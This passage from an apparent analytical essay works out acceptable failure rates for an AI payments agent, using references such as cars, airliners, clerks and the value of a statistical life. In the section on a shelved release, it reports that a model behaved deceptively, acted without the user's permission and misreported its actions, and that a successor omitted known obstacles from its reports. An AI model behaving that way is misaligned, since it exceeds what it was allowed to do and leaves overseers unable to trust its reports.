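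The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to set an acceptable failure rate. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify risks and reduce them until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. Providers must also test each system against probabilistic thresholds, set in advance, that suit its purpose. But the Act gives no number for the remaining risk or the thresholds, so a provider could choose one failure in 100 or one in a million, as long as it could defend the choice.

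Levy and Perl point out that the Act doesn't specify what form the evidence must take, and cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers's argument that providers largely certify themselves. A company that profits from selling a system therefore often decides how much risk from it is acceptable. The duty also applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and law enforcement, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that only pays invoices.

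### The release that OpenAI shelved

Without an official limit, developers apply their own. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Cross reports that in internal tests the model had behaved deceptively, acted without the user's permission and failed to report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within the scope of a task, getting authorisation and reporting its actions openly.

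These are sensible things to test, because a payments agent that exceeds its authority can lose money, and one that misreports its actions makes the loss harder to find. The decision also shows that a company's own standard can have drawbacks for the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

It is less clear how strict the bar is. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the cancellation, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI withheld one model partly because of inaccurate reporting, then released another that reported less accurately than the model already on sale. Both decisions may be right, since leaving out an obstacle can be much less serious than hiding an unauthorised action. But judging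 each model mainly against the last one risks the same gradual decline as biocreep in drug trials.

A developer's standard also has to cover everything its customers might do with a model, from writing poems to running a payroll. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra meets OpenAI's standard, a company that gives it access to a bank account still has to decide how many lost payments it can afford.

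## One agent held to each standard

The example agent misdirects ten payments of $10,000 in every million tasks. To judge that rate by cars, airliners or clerks, an analyst first has to convert each reference into wrong payments per task. For a reference with an hourly rate, the formula is:

tolerated probability per task = reference rate per hour × hours per task × (reference severity ÷ agent's severity) ÷ safety multiplier

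The first two terms give the chance that the reference technology does its harm in the three minutes (0.05 hours) the agent spends on one task. The severity ratio loosens the limit when the agent's failure is less serious than the reference technology's. The safety multiplier tightens the limit and starts here at 1.

### If a lost payment counted as a death

The simplest calculation leaves out the severity ratio, and so treats losing $10,000 as if it were as bad as a fatal crash. For cars, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) found that the average driver covers 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day, or about 31 miles an hour. Together these give 0.34 deaths per million hours of driving, so the agent would be allowed 1.7 wrong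 payments per 100 million tasks.

The speed is a little uncertain because the survey may have missed some faster driving. It estimates that drivers covered 2.95 trillion miles in 2024, while federal figures show 3.29 trillion. If the speed were 40 miles an hour, the limit would be 29 percent higher.

The aviation rate for a single failure condition, one per billion flight hours, converts to 5 wrong payments per 100 billion tasks. The rate for unchecked human slips, 3 in 1,000, is already per choice, so it needs no conversion from hours. Applying it to payments assumes that each payment involves one such choice.

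The aviation limit would allow this agent one wrong payment in 20,000 years, and the car limit one in 59 years. The human slip rate would allow 3,000 a year, at a cost of $30 million. The loosest limit is 60 million times the strictest, so an analyst who ignores severity can justify almost any failure rate by choosing a reference that permits it.

### Putting a price on severity

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that every safety-critical field ties reliability to the consequences of failure. Doing this for a payments agent requires putting a dollar value on a death. The current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, for analyses with a 2025 base year. At that value, one death is as bad as 1,420 wrong payments of $10,000 each.

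Multiplying the car limit by 1,420 gives 24 wrong payments per million tasks, or about one in 41,000. A direct calculation gives the same number. The agent works 50,000 hours a year, and that much driving would kill 0.017 people on average. At $14.2 million per death, the loss is $241,000, which equals 24 payments.

If an airliner accident kills 100 people, it is as bad as 142,000 wrong payments, and the limit from one failure condition becomes 7.1 per million, or about one in 141,000. The human slip rate stays at 3,000 per million because a slip is itself a wrong payment. This narrows the gap between the slip rate and the aviation limit to a factor of about 420.

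The table adds the other references. The agent handles a million tasks a year, so each limit is also the number of wrong payments the agent could make in a year.

| Reference | Rate used | Limit per million tasks, ignoring severity | Limit per million tasks, with severity priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked human slip | 3 per 1,000 choices | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Clerks after a second check (example) | 40 per million payments | 40 | 40 |
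| Cars | 0.34 deaths per million hours | 0.017 | 24 |
| Airliner, one failure condition | 1 per billion hours, 100 deaths each | 0.00005 | 7.1 |
| Railway equipment, failure that kills one person | 1 per 10 million hours | 0.005 | 7.1 |
| Old payment software (example) | 2 per million payments | 2 | 2 |
| Clothes dryers | 0.6 fires per million loads | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The agent's ten wrong payments are within the limits for cars and checked clerks but exceed those for airliners, railway equipment, the old software and dryers. Apart from the unchecked slip, every limit in the last column lies between 1.7 and 40, a surprisingly narrow range for such different references. Official limits for the same harm can differ more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that the tolerated yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending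 on the industry and jurisdiction.

Ignoring severity can also make AI look much worse than it is. *Cross-Domain Benchmarks*, a Delegation Risk Framework web page on estimating the risks of handing work to AI, starts from about one fatal airline accident per ten million flight hours. It assumes a task takes 30 seconds and concludes that an AI system should have about one critical failure in a billion tasks. It puts a realistic rate for AI at one in 10,000, about 100,000 times that limit. But if the critical failure were a lost payment of $10,000 and the accident killed 100 people, adjusting for severity would raise the limit to about one in 8,000, which the AI system would already meet. The page gives no source for its AI failure rate, so the comparison is only an illustration.

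### Units that resist conversion

The dryer limit depends on treating a load of laundry as equivalent to a payment. Dryer fires cause about $2.50 of property damage per dryer each year, and deaths from those fires add about $2.00 at the current price. At five loads a week, the total is 1.7 cents per load. An agent that loses an average of 1.7 cents per task misdirects 1.7 payments in a million.

An analyst could just as well compare an hour of drying with an hour of the agent's work, or one dryer with one agent. An analyst faces a similar choice with medicines such as the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, which caused about 1.3 cases of the brain infection PML per 1,000 patient-years. The table assumes that a load of laundry takes an hour and counts each PML case as a death, which overstates the harm because some patients survive.

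| Reference | What the analyst treats as equivalent | Wrong payments allowed per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dryer | One load and one task | 1.7 |
| Dryer | One hour of drying and one hour of work | 0.087 |
| Dryer | One dryer and one agent, each for a year | 0.00045 |
| Natalizumab | One hour of treatment and one hour of work | 10 |
| Natalizumab | One monthly dose and one task | About 150,000 |

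For dryers, the strictest limit allows one wrong payment in about 2,200 years, and the loosest allows nearly two a year. The limits differ because a dryer runs 260 loads a year while the agent handles a million tasks. For natalizumab, comparing one dose with one task would let the agent misdirect 15 percent of its payments. Comparing a whole course of treatment with one task gives an impossible limit of more than five wrong payments per task.

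The arithmetic is correct, but a dose of natalizumab does far more good than a payment. The drug's ratio of benefit to harm would be a more sensible standard than its rate of harm.

### Changing one choice at a time

The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers rely on uncertain data and assumptions if they can show that the uncertainty doesn't affect their conclusions. The limits for the payments agent would fail this test. Each row below changes one choice and leaves the others at their starting values.

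| Choice | Car limit per million tasks | Airliner limit per million tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 24 | 7.1 | – |
| Ignore severity | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 1,420 or 142,000 times stricter |
| One fault costs 1,000 customers a payment each | 0.024 faults | 0.0071 faults | 1,000 times stricter |
| All of an airliner's systems, not one failure condition | – | 710 | 100 times looser |
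| Clock time, for an agent that takes 10 seconds | 1.3 | 0.39 | 18 times stricter |
| Safety multiplier of 5 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 5 times stricter |

Whether to put a dollar value on severity matters most. Once an analyst has done that, the assumption that errors are independent has the largest effect. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent and each handles a million payments a year. At the car limit, they would together suffer about 24,000 separate losses a year, or 66 a day. If a single fault instead costs every company one payment, the loss is $10 million, and the same allowance covers only 24 such faults a year.

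Some analysts use an exponent of 1.2 to give large accidents extra weight, which reduces the allowance to about six faults a year. If a worse fault, such as a bad update, misdirected one payment in 100 for a day, the 1,000 companies would lose 40,000 payments, and the allowance would cover one such day about every 20 months.

Aviation's limit for a whole aircraft, one catastrophe per ten million hours, is a closer match than its limit for a single failure condition, because the agent's limit covers every way of losing a payment. But the whole-aircraft figure would allow 710 wrong payments a year, which would cost $7.1 million, while the agent saves only $2 million in wages. Aviation, usually the strictest reference in discussions of AI, would therefore permit an agent that costs more than it saves.

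This happens partly because an airliner with 100 passengers provides 100 passenger-hours of travel for each hour in the air. Dividing by the number of passengers brings the limit back down to 7.1, the same as for a single failure condition, but only because both adjustments happen to be factors of 100. The close agreement in the first table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

How time is measured matters when the agent is faster than a person. If a new version takes 10 seconds to do what takes a clerk three minutes, a limit based on clock time becomes 18 times stricter, even though suppliers are no worse off. Using the clerk's three minutes avoids this, but it doesn't help with tasks that no person has done.

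A third option comes from an aviation rule for failures that matter only in one phase of a flight, such as landing. The FAA calculates the probability of these failures per flight and then divides by one hour, so that a manufacturer can't lower the rate by averaging over hours of cruising. An agent can likewise lose money only when it releases a payment. Treating each payment as a flight would raise the limit from 7.1 to 142 per million.

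The safety multiplier has the smallest effect in the table, but it can still reverse a decision. The agent's ten wrong payments are within the car limit at parity, but any multiplier above 2.4 puts them outside it. People in China and South Korea who judged self-driving cars wanted a multiplier of 3.5 where only property was at stake, which would reduce the limit to about seven wrong payments.

The measured inputs matter less than these choices. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. If drivers in both states travel at the national average speed, the limit would be 10 using Rhode Island's rate and 35 using New Mexico's. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the national rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would give a limit of about 22, though the first quarter is usually a little safer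 than the rest of the year.

### Objections to pricing deaths

The most obvious objection is that a death and a sum of money are different kinds of loss. Few people would agree that 1,420 companies each losing $10,000 is as bad as one person dying. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains that people weigh the risk of injury and death in private decisions, such as which job to take or which product to buy. Those decisions can help estimate what a safer junction is worth, but the people making them have not agreed that the same dollar value can set how much money strangers may lose.

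The price is also partly a policy choice. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, up to about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because it thought the higher value made its rules more vulnerable to lawsuits.

The agent's limit also loosens when the dollar value assigned to a death rises. The transportation department's figure for 2015 was $9.6 million, which would allow the agent 16 wrong payments a year by the car standard. At $14.2 million, it would be allowed 24. Part of the increase is inflation, which also makes a $10,000 loss less serious. But some of it reflects higher incomes, and it would be strange to make suppliers accept more lost payments because the government now values lives more highly.

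The formula gives this result because it treats the danger of driving as the amount of harm the agent is allowed to cause. A society that valued life more would normally make cars safer, which would lower the car limit. But if the analyst raises the price put on a life before the roads have improved, the limit rises.

Still, anyone who refuses to put a price on a death must either treat a lost payment as equally bad or stop comparing the two. Even a very rough price is better than treating them as equal. The car limit would be 1.7 at $1 million per death and 170 at $100 million. That range is wide, but both figures are within a factor of 15 of the limit of 24, whereas ignoring severity gives 0.017, which is about 1,400 times lower than 24.

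A price can also hide rare disasters in an average. At the car limit, the formula would let the agent misdirect a $5 million payment about once every 21 years. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, recommends reporting a severity-weighted rate alongside the plain rate and counting the most severe events separately. It suggests immediately blocking any action that breaks a fixed safety rule, and using a rate mainly to notice trends and decide when to retest the agent.

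### Choosing by function or by type of harm

The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that no single level of risk was always acceptable, and it listed factors that could affect the judgement. The list, which Fischhoff quotes, includes how severe and reversible the harm is, how familiar the risk is, whether people chose it, whether they receive compensation, and what the alternatives are. No existing technology matches the payments agent on all of these, so an analyst has to decide which matter most.

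One approach is to compare the agent with whatever does the same job. An agent that handles invoices, for example, can be compared with clerks. Because both handle the same invoices, the comparison doesn't require putting a price on a death or converting from hours.

The clerks' record doesn't cover some kinds of harm an agent can do, such as deleting the ledger. Some jobs have no record at all. Levy and Perl give the examples of emergency response and urgent medical triage, which have depended on human instinct and have no agreed failure rate, nor an accident history from which to derive one. They want regulators to hold public deliberations on acceptable failure rates, and standards bodies such as ISO to turn the results into enforceable standards.

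Comparing an agent with a technology that causes the same type of harm avoids having to put a dollar value on deaths. Dryers cause about one cent of property damage per load, so a standard based only on that damage would allow the agent about one wrong payment in a million tasks. For an agent that answers patients' questions, the natural references are technologies that can cause deaths. If that agent were held to the death rate of cars, its three-minute conversations could cause at most one death in 59 million.

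However, people tolerate the same harm at very different rates when the benefits differ. An analyst who compared only the harms could use the death rate from either dryers or natalizumab as the standard.

### Choosing by who bears the risk

Suppliers did not choose the agent and do not share its savings, so they are more like people who live near a nuclear plant than like drivers or patients. The American safety goal for nuclear plants would allow each neighbour a yearly risk of prompt death of about one in two million. At $14.2 million per death, that is an expected loss of $7.10 a year.

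Suppose the company has 2,000 suppliers and each receives 500 payments a year. If ten payments in a million go wrong, each supplier would lose $50 a year on average, about seven times the nuclear figure. To meet the nuclear figure, the agent could make only 1.4 wrong payments a year.

Fischhoff gives the best argument for this approach. He thinks most citizens would endorse his test, which requires a net benefit for everyone, because it protects individuals when the greatest good for the greatest number would come at their expense. The test also encourages companies to compensate people. If the payments company sent a replacement within a day, so that a supplier lost only a $50 late fee, the expected loss would fall to 25 cents a year.

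He recognises that a person with a veto could demand far more than the risk is worth, so he proposes applying the values of people with reasonable attitudes to risk. He compares this with the compulsory purchase of land for roads, where the owner receives the market price but can't hold out for more. He suggests that jury-like panels of ordinary citizens, given time to think, decide what is reasonable.

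This approach is an unreliable way to set numerical limits, though. With 20,000 suppliers instead of 2,000, the same $7.10 per supplier would allow 14 wrong payments a year instead of 1.4, because more suppliers share the loss. A missing $10,000 also matters far more to a self-employed electrician than to a large manufacturer.

### Choosing by the available alternatives

A company has to choose between the agent and an alternative, so the failure rate of the best alternative is the most relevant fact. That alternative might be the old software, which would also be the preferred reference under the railway rules.

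But the old software may be unable to read some invoices. If it could handle only half of them, the alternative to the agent would be software for that half and clerks for the rest. Together they would misdirect 21 payments in a million if both halves were equally difficult. The agent's ten in a million would then be an improvement, although it would be too many if the software could handle every invoice.

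The alternatives may also include using an agent to check people's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for measuring how much safer a system becomes when an agent is added as an extra layer, because people get tired and miss things. Suppose the agent catches half of the 40 wrong payments that get past both clerks. That leaves 20, even if the agent would be far too unreliable to make payments by itself. The paper adds that the measurement has to include how people respond to the agent. If the second clerk became complacent and missed 20 percent of errors instead of 10 percent, the total would return to 40.

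The main danger of this approach is that a poor alternative makes the standard too lenient. In a district with no doctor, an agent that gave dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100 might still be better than nothing, but that wouldn't justify keeping that failure rate as the limit after a safer agent became available. The company also has an incentive to describe the alternatives to its agent as worse than they are.

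### Using several references as bounds

Since every reference has a different weakness, an analyst could use a few to set an upper and a lower bound, as British regulators do for industrial risks. For the payments agent, the clerks' 40 could be the upper bound, because suppliers would be worse off with an agent that did worse than the clerks. The old software's two could be the lower bound, below which the company needn't look for further improvements. Between the two bounds, the company would have to adopt every safeguard worth its cost.

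This makes the limit depend less on any single comparison and leaves room for learning. When data on a new system are lacking, the FAA lets a manufacturer build extra caution into its analysis and relax it once experience in service supports the change, for instance by checking a part less often. The payments company could similarly start near the lower bound by sending more payments to clerks, then give the agent more of the work as its record improved.

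However, whoever chooses the references also sets the bounds. A provider that wanted a lax limit could include the unchecked human slip as a reference and raise the upper bound to 3,000. Another could use the airliner figure for a whole aircraft and get 710. Averaging the references would be worse, because a single lax one would dominate the average. A provider should therefore have to justify each reference before it knows how often its agent fails.

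### Doing without a reference

Fischhoff and colleagues objected to deriving acceptable risk from past practice. A direct cost-benefit analysis avoids their objections, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* finds that few regulators have done one systematically, and that most seem to have copied limits from other industries or jurisdictions.

Suppose the agent would misdirect 60 payments a year without safeguards. The company can choose from three safeguards, and it starts with the one that saves the most relative to its cost.

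| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Wrong payments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the account holder's name | $50,000 | 40 payments, $400,000 | 20 |
| Telephone new suppliers | $80,000 | 12 payments, $120,000 | 8 |
| Have a clerk reread every invoice | $150,000 | 5 payments, $50,000 | 3 |

The first two safeguards are worth buying and the third isn't, so the tolerable rate is eight in a million. The agent's current rate of ten is too high, even though it is within the limits for cars and clerks, because the company can prevent two more losses for less than those losses would cost. A major advantage of this method is that the limit changes with what is possible. If the price of rereading invoices fell to $40,000, the tolerable rate would fall to three.

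The result depends on which losses the company counts. If a missing payment costs a small supplier $40,000 in total because it can't pay its own staff, rereading invoices would prevent $200,000 of harm and be worth its original price. A company that doesn't have to compensate suppliers has little reason to find out how much they lose. If an agent could kill someone, the company also has to put a price on a death, so setting the standard without a reference technology doesn't avoid that objection.

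Benefits can be just as hard to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a compromise from shipping, where regulators applied the ratio of risk to benefit that society accepts in other industries. If a comparable industry lost two cents to accidents for every dollar of benefit, an agent that saved $2 million a year could lose $40,000 a year, or four payments. According to the paper, company revenue may not reflect many of AI's benefits, such as advances in basic science. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose model but a small one for the payments agent, whose main benefit is the wages it saves.
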